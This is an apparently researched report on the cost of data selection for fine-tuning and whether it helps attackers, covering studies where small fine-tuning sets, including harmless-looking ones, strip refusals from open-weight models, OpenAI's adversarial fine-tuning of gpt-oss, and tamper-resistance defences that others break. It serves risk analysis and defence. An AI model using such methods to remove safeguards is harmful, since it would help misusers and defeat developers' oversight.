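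With a scorer the size of the model, scoring takes more than twice as many operations as the training that follows, because the scorer has to process the whole pool. With the larger scorer, scoring and training together take slightly more operations than training on the whole pool.

Dividing the total by the cost of full training gives a general rule:

share of full cost = f + S / (3 × N × E)

where f is the fraction kept, S the scorer's parameters, N the trained model's parameters and E the number of epochs. The second term doesn't depend on f, so beyond some point a smaller subset hardly lowers the bill. With S equal to N and three epochs, that term is one ninth, and no subset can cut the cost more than ninefold. With a single epoch the limit is threefold.

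Methods that compute gradients need more compute, because a gradient takes about as much as three forward passes. Computing one for every example in the pool therefore takes as much compute as an epoch of training. LESS does this at four points in training, so by this estimate it uses as much compute as four epochs, one more than the run in the example. It uses LoRA, which reduces the compute for each gradient, but someone who trains only one model still saves almost nothing.

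Some scores require the full training run that selection was supposed to avoid. Pandia and colleagues tested five measures of how difficult an example is. Perplexity, which rises with the model's loss on the answer, takes one forward pass. Three others require training a model on the whole data set: confidence is the average probability the model assigns to the right answer across training epochs, variability is how much that probability fluctuates, and variance of gradients tracks how much the gradients change. The fifth, pointwise V-usable information, compares a model trained normally with one trained on blank inputs, so it takes two full runs.

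Scoring the 577,000 tokens of CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, takes 8.1 × 10¹⁵ operations with perplexity, 7.3 × 10¹⁶ with each of the next three scores, and 1.45 × 10¹⁷ with the fifth. (The paper lists these figures under its 8-billion-parameter model, but they fit the token count only for its 7-billion-parameter model.) The other four scores can save computation only if someone reuses them, perhaps to train other models on the same data.

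### GPU-hours and dollars

Dividing the number of operations in a training run by the hardware's speed gives the time it takes. If an A100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, sustains 40% of its listed peak, it performs 125 trillion operations a second, or 4.5 × 10¹⁷ an hour. Chen and colleagues' estimate for training on all of Alpaca implies a rental price of $5.12 per GPU-hour. That price dates from 2023, but multiplying the same hours by a current price gives an updated cost.

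At that speed and price, training the 8-billion-parameter model on the whole pool takes 32 GPU-hours and costs about $164. Training on a published or random 5% takes 1.6 hours and costs about $8. Scoring the pool with a model of the same size adds $18, for a total of $26. Training on 5% therefore saves at most about $156 on this run, however good the selection.

Actual speeds may be lower. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) lists 8.27 × 10¹⁸ operations and 54 hours for the selection stage of LESS, which is roughly a third of the assumed speed. At that rate, full training would cost about $490 and training on the subset about $25. Academic experiments cost even less. The largest question set that Pandia and colleagues used has 3.7 million tokens, and training a 7-billion-parameter model on it for three epochs takes about one GPU-hour at the assumed speed.

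Selection saves more money when the model is larger or the developer trains it many times. For a model with 70 billion parameters, full training on the same pool would cost about $1,430. Training on a subset chosen by the 8-billion-parameter scorer would cost about $90, including the scoring, or about a sixteenth as much. A developer who tries eight combinations of training settings on the smaller model pays for eight training runs but scores the pool only once, so selection cuts the total from about $1,310 to $84.

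### When scoring pays for itself

Cheaper training is worthwhile only if the same money couldn't have produced a better model another way. Yin and Rush therefore compared methods at equal total cost, counting both scoring the data and training. They trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on up to about 100 million tokens, and tested them on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

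BM25, a formula from search engines, rates texts by the words they share with the target examples. It used the least compute of the scorers, about 10⁸ operations, which is negligible. A small embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, took 4.4 × 10¹⁶. Perplexity scoring with a 7-billion-parameter model took 1.53 × 10¹⁸, close to the figure in the worked example, and LESS took more than five times as many as perplexity scoring.

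When Yin and Rush counted only the compute used for training, LESS did best. When they added the compute used for scoring, BM25 and the embedding model did better for trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Perplexity and LESS did better only when the trained model had 70 billion parameters and the scorer still had 7 billion. Yin and Rush fitted curves to these results and estimated that perplexity scoring is worth its compute when the trained model is about five times as large as the scorer, and gradient scoring when it is about ten times as large. The fivefold figure is an extrapolation, because they tested a model ten times the scorer's size but not one five times its size, which would have 35 billion parameters.

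Reusing LESS's gradients for several target tasks also spreads the compute used for scoring across them. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, LESS matched the best trade-off between compute and performance at ten tasks and beat it at 20.

Scoring the data with a much smaller model can also reduce computation. Nayak and colleagues computed LESS's gradients with models of about 135 million parameters to choose data for a 7-billion-parameter model. Two of these small models matched or beat random sampling on all five tasks, and sometimes beat selection by the 7-billion-parameter model. In the worked example, computing gradients from a 135-million-parameter scorer at four points would take about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the total would still be about 14 times lower than for full training. But another small model, Pythia-160M, chose data no better than random for several tasks, and Nayak and colleagues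 couldn't say what makes a small scorer work.

Scoring again takes a lot of compute when the pool is very large. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected from pools of up to 5.8 million examples, whereas most earlier studies used 100,000 to 200,000. They left LESS out of the largest tests because its gradients required too much compute. Their preferred method, RDS+, runs each example through the model to be trained and averages the model's final internal states, giving later tokens more weight. It then picks the candidates most similar to examples of the target tasks.

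To select data, RDS+ runs a forward pass over 5.8 million examples, which takes as much compute as training for two epochs on about 970,000 of them, if the examples have similar lengths. Ivison and colleagues found that, for the same total compute, RDS+ gave better results than random sampling when they selected about 326,000 examples or more, and worse results when they selected fewer.

### Random sampling as the alternative

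In the worked example, training on a random subset of the same size also cuts compute 20-fold, so that saving doesn't depend on selection. Selection can, however, reach the same quality with fewer examples. Suppose a chosen 5% is as good as a random 10%. Training on the random 10% takes 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations, while choosing the 5% with a scorer of the model's own size and then training on it takes 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Random sampling therefore uses less compute, even though it needs twice the data. But someone who downloads the chosen subset doesn't have to score the data, and so needs half as much compute as someone who samples at random.

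Chosen examples may not be better than random ones at all. In a November 2026 paper, Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight models Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on CommonsenseQA, Social IQa and CosmosQA, three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday reasoning. They picked sets on which full fine-tuning raised accuracy by at least ten points, so that good data could make a difference. They then trained on between 1% and 75% of each set, choosing examples at random or by one of the five difficulty scores.

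Most of the accuracy curves, including those for random subsets, levelled off by the time the models had seen half of the data. Half of the data was therefore largely redundant, and it mattered little which half. The difficulty score that worked best varied with the data set, but random sampling was competitive throughout and often performed best.

The explanation that Pandia and colleagues propose is coverage. Difficult examples tend to resemble one another, so a subset made up of them leaves out much of the pool. To measure this, they grouped the pool into clusters of similar examples and compared each cluster's share of the pool, P, with its share of the subset, Q:

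JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), with M = (P + Q) / 2

Here KL(P, M), a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is the sum of P × log(P / M) over the clusters. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when every cluster has the same share in the subset as in the pool. For a pool with two equal clusters, JSD is about 0.005 if the subset is split 60 to 40 between them and about 0.10 if it is split 90 to 10.

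Random subsets had the lowest divergence for every model, data set and subset size. Across methods and sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90 (−1 would mean that accuracy always fell as divergence rose). Some of this correlation may reflect subset size, because a larger subset resembles the pool more closely and also gives the model more to learn from. Pandia and colleagues say they have not established cause.

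A second experiment supports their explanation more directly. Models trained with their clustering method, which takes one random example from each cluster, did about as well as those trained on random subsets, and with 25% of the data they came close to models trained on all of it. Taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster didn't help, and it reduced accuracy when the subset was small. Choosing examples from across the pool evidently helped more than choosing hard ones.

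Random sampling did worse on Tülu 3, a mixture of training data from many domains, some of which a small random sample can easily miss. Pandia and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on parts of a 50,000-example sample and tested it on general knowledge (MMLU), difficult reasoning (BBH) and Python programming (HumanEval). The clustering method beat random sampling in 11 of 15 comparisons and tied one. With 5% of the data, the model scored 62.6 on MMLU using clustering and 61.2 using random sampling, compared with 62.2 when trained on all 50,000 examples.

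The advantage on MMLU and BBH never exceeded 1.4 points, a difference that changing the seed can produce in such experiments. On programming it reached 3.8 points, but even training on 25% of the data scored well below training on the full sample (40.2 against 45.9). The early plateau on multiple-choice questions is therefore a poor guide to how much data a model needs to learn to write code.

### Small budgets and specific targets

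Selection is more likely to help when the developer wants one particular skill and can train on only a few examples. Nayak and colleagues (February 2026) trained Llama 2 7B on subsets of 500 to 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000, for five target tasks. With the same rule for picking examples, LESS's gradients gave the best results on three tasks: difficult reasoning, multilingual question answering and a harder version of MMLU. RDS+ did best on school mathematics, and random sampling was competitive on programming with the larger subsets.

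To test whether similarity to the target predicts usefulness, they also sorted the pool into ten bands by similarity and trained a model on 500 examples from each. LESS's gradients were the only measure of similarity for which the loss on the target examples rose steadily as the bands became less similar. Lower loss didn't always mean better answers, though. In the most similar band, a simple embedding model led to higher scores than LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss.

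Cycling through the target examples worked best for selecting small subsets, while methods that match the subset to the target examples as a whole did better for larger ones. The original LESS rule, which takes the candidates with the highest similarity to any target example, did worse than the others on three tasks. On average, gradient-based selection had its clearest lead with small subsets and lost much of that lead as the subsets grew.

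Nayak and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the advantage of the best-matched subset over a random one of the same size B is at most

C × [a × B^(−1/d) + b × B^(−1/2) + distance(pool, target) + distance(best subset, target)]

where C, a and b don't depend on B, and d is the number of values that represent each example. The first two terms shrink as B grows, because a larger random sample resembles the pool more closely. The distance between pool and target remains, so selection can keep an advantage when the pool contains mostly irrelevant material.

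The theorem sets an upper limit on the advantage but doesn't predict its size. LESS uses 8,192 numbers per example, and with that many, raising B from 500 to 10,000 lowers the first term by less than 0.04%, far too little to explain a visible decline. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the data may vary along many fewer dimensions, in which case the term would fall faster.

In *Train on Validation (ToV)*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) found the pattern that the distance term suggests. Their method relies on the product of two gradients being the same in either order. If training on a candidate would lower the loss on the target, training on the target should lower the loss on the candidate. So they trained briefly on 1,024 target examples and selected the candidates on which the model's predictions changed most. They filled half of each subset with these and drew the other half at random.

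In experiments with Llama 3 8B, averaged over ten runs, selecting up to 8,192 examples from a pool of 36,864 led to lower loss than choosing examples at random. In some cases, the improvement was at least as large as that from doubling the data. The advantage was small when the whole pool came from the same source as the target.

The experiment shows that selection can make better use of scarce data, but not that it saves computation. Jain and colleagues gave every model the same number of training steps, so a model with fewer examples repeated them more often. Scoring required eight forward passes over most of the pool, which takes nearly as much computation as training on it for three epochs.

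Better scoring methods may widen the lead over random sampling. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) follows Nayak and colleagues' fine-tuning procedure on mathematics and programming, and uses a network trained on 50,000 examples to score about 197,000. Its subsets beat random ones by 4.92 points on average, those chosen by LESS by 2.55, and those chosen by RDS+ by 1.95. The two older methods therefore also beat random sampling in this comparison, LESS by about 2.4 points and RDS+ by about 3.

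Changing the data pool can change the ranking of methods. Nayak and colleagues found that on Dolci Instruct, a newer pool, RDS+ and the embedding model matched or beat LESS, and the link between budget and the best selection rule disappeared. In some settings, even the strongest methods did no better than the model before fine-tuning. Comparing the methods only with random sampling would not show this, since the selected and random subsets might both have made the model worse.

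Noise in the pool matters too, because a random sample contains about the same share of bad examples as the pool. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compared selection methods using the same training settings and 10,000 examples for each. Its own method beat the best of the others, which included random sampling, by about 2% to 3% on Llama 3 8B and usually by 1% to 2% on Qwen2.5 7B. On one of the noisier pools, the Llama model scored 4.89 points higher when trained on the selected examples than when trained on the whole pool.

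Selecting from a larger pool helps some methods and hurts others. When Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples for each task from a pool of 200,000, RDS+ averaged 46.4 and random sampling with equal shares from each source averaged 42.2. When they selected from all 5.8 million examples, RDS+ rose to 50.5, while random sampling fell to 41.1 and IFD, the loss-ratio method, fell from 38.7 to 35.8. A larger pool contains more good examples, but also more bad ones that a faulty scoring method ranks highly.

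### Baselines and judges

Many favourable results compare a chosen subset with the full data set rather than with a random subset of the same size. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) reports that models trained on a chosen 10% of two instruction sets beat models trained on all the data, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. The paper's main tables don't include models trained on a random 10%, so they don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the data and how much from training on less of it.

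Their medical experiment does include random sampling. They kept 30% of a medical question-and-answer set, and the chosen subset beat the random one in all six comparisons, by 2.5 to 19.7 points. But some of the random results were surprisingly poor. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 29.5% on a multiple-choice medical exam after training on the random subset, compared with 44.2% after training on the full set. The table gives one figure per model and no score for the model before fine-tuning, so an unlucky run may account for part of the gap.

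In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared subsets of the Alpaca data with the full set. Training on random subsets always gave worse results than training on the full set, but a chosen 1% (520 examples) gave better results. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* reports a similar result with 5% to 15% of Alpaca. Random subsets often did worse than the full set, especially the smallest ones, while chosen subsets matched or exceeded it in many settings.

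Language models judged these contests, and the usual score is

winning score = 1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons

so anything above 1 favours the subset. Such scores can differ greatly between studies of the same method. By this formula, human judges gave the original 5% IFD model a score of 1.23 against the full Alpaca set. When Jiang and colleagues applied IFD to Llama 2 7B and used GPT-4 as the judge, the 5% model scored 0.85, so it lost. The two tests used different base models as well as different judges, and either could have reversed the result.

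Results on tests with fixed answers can also conflict with a judge's ratings within the same experiment. Ivison and colleagues used IFD to choose 326,000 examples for several tasks at once. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, the resulting model scored 57.4, while a model trained on a balanced random subset scored 43.2. On SQuAD, which requires finding the answer to a question in a passage, the IFD model scored 17.0 and the random one 87.9. Averaged over all seven tests, the IFD model scored 35.7 and the random one 47.5. Ivison and colleagues found that IFD favoured particular sources, and they link its strength on AlpacaEval to training data written by GPT models.

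## Whether lower training cost changes what a malicious actor can do

A malicious actor might fine-tune an open-weight model to stop it refusing harmful requests, or to teach it a dangerous new skill. Removing refusals takes so little data that selection can hardly make it cheaper. Teaching a skill takes much more data, but training computation is often a small part of the expense. Chan and colleagues argue that cheaper fine-tuning will lead more people to attack. Their argument therefore applies to data selection only to the extent that selection helps teach new skills.

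### Removing refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) published the best-known measurement in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They tested the models on 330 other harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the harmful response rate, which is the share of responses rated 5.

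| Harmful examples in training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The ten-example run on Llama 2 updated the weights only five times. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train the safeguards. Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training makes fairly shallow changes to a model, which would explain why so little data reverses them.

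Data selection would save an attacker almost nothing here. Llama 2's harmfulness rate rose from 50% to 80% when the training set grew from 10 examples to 50, so 10 examples chosen by a perfect scorer might have been enough to reach 80%. If each example has 500 tokens and the model sees it five times, the other 40 examples come to 100,000 tokens. Training on them would take about 34 seconds on the A100 GPU in the earlier cost estimates and cost about five cents. Scoring a large pool to find the best ten would cost more than that.

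The training data doesn't have to look harmful. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no harmful content, and the moderation tools they tried flagged none of them. Training on these examples raised the harmful response rate from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1% for Llama 2.

Both models are now obsolete, but ordinary safety training is still easy to undo. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, dozens of training steps are usually enough. People can also remove safeguards without training. Most misusers have no reason to do the work themselves, because others have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards, and many of these are free to download.

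Some recent models have few safeguards for fine-tuning to remove. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts designed to defeat them.

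### Teaching a dangerous skill

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous fine-tuning could make an open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model, with about 120 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

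OpenAI assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical experts, the ability to collect specialised data, a strong reinforcement learning system, and a GPU budget that might reach seven figures in dollars. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the approaches that earned a reward more likely. OpenAI used the same reinforcement learning system that it uses for its own reasoning models.

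Wallace and colleagues first trained the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and scores on general tests held up. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser, drawing on public question sets, internal ones that OpenAI had built partly with outside specialists, and synthetic exercises for the skill where the model trailed human experts most. They note that assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

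OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. On four internal biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek with a browser. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats.

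The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but seldom by much. It matched Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge, and its lead over all three of the other models on long written answers was within the margin of error. It was clearly ahead on a test of identifying what went wrong in real laboratory procedures, but gpt-oss was already clearly ahead on that test before the extra training. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in written protocols.

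Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. On the long written answers, for example, the released model scored zero because it refused to respond, while the fine-tuned one scored above the experts' baseline of 20%. This suggests that even an attacker with little money could get much of the gain.

Cybersecurity training improved the model even less. The team used 264 competition-style hacking challenges and gave the model a terminal with standard security tools. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Without hints, every model failed every simulated attack on a network. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of weaknesses that would matter in any field, such as wasting time, misusing tools and giving up on promising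 ideas.

In one part of the study, Wallace and colleagues used a simple form of data selection. They had a forerunner of o3 attempt the challenges, kept only the successful solutions, and fine-tuned gpt-oss on those. This produced no improvement. Letting the model make many attempts helped more, but they estimated it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional ones. Cheaper training wouldn't lower the cost of running the model that many times. It would also be hard to make so many tries against a live system unnoticed.

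Fine-tuning might be able to do more than this. OpenAI had put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so a less thoroughly trained model might have improved more. The specialised data sets were small, and the cybersecurity set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The comparison has the opposite fault, because the rival open-weight models got no such training, so it understates their worst case. OpenAI also had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release.

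### What selection makes cheaper

An attacker who wanted to repeat OpenAI's exercise would need several things besides computing power, and data selection helps with few of them.

| What the attacker needs | Effect of data selection |
|---|---|
| Training computation | Falls with the size of the subset, minus the cost of scoring |
| GPU memory | None |
| A capable model to start from | None |
| Source data | Can find relevant examples in a large pool, but cannot create them |
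| Subject expertise | Little, since someone has to supply target examples and judge the results |
| Tasks and tools for reinforcement learning | None |
| Laboratory skills, equipment and materials | None |

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested some safeguards by fine-tuning models with 6.9 billion parameters on 24,453 biology documents. Other researchers had chosen the subject matter to be related to biological threats but fairly harmless. Training took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, which comes to $340 at an assumed $10 per GPU-hour. Training on a selected 5% of the documents would save at most $323. By comparison, the project that supplied the documents spent over $200,000 on its data sets and tests.

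O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Even if the data cost only $20,000, saving $323 on training would reduce the total by less than 2%. They admit that nobody has a good understanding of how the effort put into such data relates to the harm a model can do after training on it. The expense of the data falls mainly on whoever makes it first. If that person shares it, the next attacker pays nothing for it, and training is again the larger cost.

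The savings also depend on model size. Training a model a hundred times as large on the same documents would cost about $34,000 if every parameter took part in the computation, and selection could then save enough to matter to a small group. The group would still need enough GPUs to hold the model in memory.

Selection could help an attacker most with finding source data, because a targeted method such as LESS might save weeks of searching. Many misusers roughly fit the conditions that favour such methods (a narrow skill, a small budget and a mostly irrelevant pool). But the gains in the previous section were usually a few points on harmless subjects, and it is unknown how far they would carry over to a dangerous skill. No method can select what the pool lacks, such as the tacit laboratory knowledge that Chan and colleagues describe.

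Cheaper reinforcement learning would be more worrying. If careful choice of tasks cut the cost of a run from $1 million to $200,000, many more groups could afford one. But the savings in the previous section come from supervised fine-tuning, so they aren't evidence that reinforcement learning could get that much cheaper.

### Filtering dangerous subjects out of pretraining

Developers can try to offset cheaper fine-tuning by making a model harder to misuse before they release it. O'Brien and colleagues used data selection in pretraining to keep a model from learning a subject, then tested whether it was harder to corrupt than a model trained not to discuss that subject.

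A simple program checks each document against a list of technical terms. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and stay in the training set. The stricter version of the filter removes all the others. In the milder version, a small classifier checks these documents during the last stage of pretraining and restores the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, because word matching was enough for most of the text.

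O'Brien and colleagues then pretrained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the missing subject, they scored no better than chance when they rated each answer separately, and somewhat better when they could compare the options.

The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the subject filtered out of their training data. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models dangerous knowledge.

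When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage that contained the answer, it answered well, so an attacker could make up for some of the missing knowledge with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a helpful passage. If a search tool can find the passage, though, a person can also read it without a model. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. For instance, models trained without toxic text did not reliably become harder to misuse. Filtering therefore offers little protection for refusals, which are the cheapest safeguard to remove.

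The experiment used multiple-choice questions to test small models that had not been trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology data sets, yet gpt-oss did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut this way. The two findings may be compatible, since a large model can learn a lot from half of the material, while O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all of it. Such results are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how much they filtered.

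### Training models to resist tampering

Other defences act on a model that already has the knowledge. In tamper-resistant training, the developer typically simulates an attack and adjusts the weights so that the attack works less well. A successful defence would force an attacker to use more data, more training steps or both.

Developers of defences against harmful fine-tuning often report that their methods withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Other researchers usually break the same defences within several hundred steps, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Methods that do survive repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. A likely weakness is that developers train each defence against a narrow range of attacks, and a real attacker can use one outside that range.

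The number of fine-tuning steps is also a poor measure of an attack's cost. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra expense. Even several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The number of fine-tuning steps needed to break a defence also depends on the data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites several studies in which the contents of the fine-tuning set greatly affected how well an attack worked. A defence that held for 5,000 steps on one data set might fail much sooner on a better one. Tests could therefore overstate how well a defence would hold against an attacker who selects data, unless the testers also choose their data carefully. The attacker would still save little money.

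The paper describes 16 unsolved technical problems, from pretraining to monitoring models after release. Solving several of them would directly make an attacker's work harder. These include determining which kinds of knowledge can be kept out of a model by filtering its training data, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. Other problems concern measurement. For example, most tests of tampering use only fine-tuning, although an attacker could combine it with merging models or other changes to the weights.

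Some of the proposals would limit access or make people who misuse models easier to trace. A developer could release a model in stages, for example by keeping some of its layers on a company server while outsiders run the rest. This would delay full fine-tuning, but in the small models studied so far, attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Watermarks in the weights could help investigators identify a modified model. This would make punishment more likely, which Chan and colleagues count as raising the cost of an attack. However, fine-tuning, merging or quantization can make current watermarks undetectable.

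Few developers report using any of this. The paper examined documentation for the ten most-downloaded families of open-weight language and multimodal models released in 2025, counting one family per organisation.

| Safeguard | Families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Removing unsafe training data | 6 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 |
| Tests after deliberate tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
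| Staged release | 0 |
| Ways to trace a model | 0 |

A developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, so the true numbers could be higher. Thinking Machines Lab has since run its own fine-tuning study for the Inkling models. But a company that releases weights has a weak incentive to make them resistant, because it bears the full cost and gets little of the benefit.

### Evidence from real use

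Open-weight models have become capable enough at hacking that an attacker may not need to fine-tune one. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on a set of 70 tasks.

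In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the gap averaged four months in early 2026. Neither figure measures the effect of fine-tuning, but both help in judging how useful it is to an attacker. An attacker who waits half a year can download a model about as good as today's best closed ones, whereas OpenAI's specialised training in 2025 hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking.

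In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the American and British governments tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

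The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network and the designers had built in a way through.

UK AISI and CAISI report no results for a fine-tuned version of Kimi K3, so the scores show only what an attacker can do without fine-tuning the model. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tested tasks, so an attacker has little reason to pay to remove refusals. OpenAI's study used different simulated networks, but no model completed one of them without hints in 2025. Newer models seem to have changed what an attacker can do far more than OpenAI's fine-tuning did.

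Reports of actual attacks also suggest that the price of using models matters more than the price of training them. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about attacks by AI agents in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, an explanation that does not involve fine-tuning. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker.

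In its assessment of the cyber threat up to 2027, the NCSC expects that in the near term only highly capable states will have the investment, training data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced cyber operations. Most other groups will use or repurpose existing models, and the release of capable open models probably makes it easier to build narrow tools for both attack and defence. Fine-tuning is one way to repurpose a model, so cheaper training could help these groups. But according to the assessment, they also lack good training data and expertise, which data selection does not provide.

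The clearest evidence that fine-tuning contributes to real harm comes from image models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. It also cites language models that people have fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Cheaper training helps only the few people who make these models, not the many who download them, so it would increase harm only if the makers produced more models or better ones.

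## How the choice of data affects a model's safeguards

Deliberately removing a model's refusals takes only a few examples, but developers can also weaken safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a model more likely to answer harmful requests, and some harmless examples weaken safeguards far more than others. Two developers can train the same model on subsets of the same size and get the same gain on their task, but end up with safeguards of very different strength.

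### Same size, different safeguards

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) gave an early demonstration in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained heavily for safety. After removing openly harmful examples and refusals from Alpaca, they ranked the rest by their likely effect on safety and fine-tuned the model on 100 examples at a time. They then gave it 520 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 rate each response from 1 to 5. The harmful response rate is again the share rated 5, and each figure is the average of five runs.

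| Training data | Harmful response rate | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| 100 highest-ranked, using the model's internal states | 71.0% | 2.0 |
| 100 highest-ranked, using gradients | 66.5% | 5.5 |
| 100 lowest-ranked, using gradients | 3.8% | 1.3 |
| All of Alpaca | 34.6% | 9.2 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 65.8% | 3.0 |

The highest and lowest rates, 71.0% and 3.8%, come from two different rankings, but the gradient ranking alone covers nearly the same range. Its top 100 harmless examples weakened the model's safeguards about as much as 100 openly harmful ones. The rate for the full Alpaca dataset falls between the highest and lowest, but that comparison is looser because the model saw all of Alpaca once in large batches and each small subset five times in smaller ones. The rates for random subsets had a standard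 deviation of 8.6 points, so a developer who drew one subset and tested the model once could easily have seen a rate of 5% or 20%.

A second experiment shows that a model's score on a task is a poor guide to the state of its safeguards. He et al. trained the same model on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a standard dataset, and measured its accuracy and safety.

| 100 mathematics problems | Accuracy | Harmful response rate |
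|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 21.0% | 53.4% |
| Random | 21.0% | 41.0% |
| Lowest-ranked | 19.2% | 19.4% |

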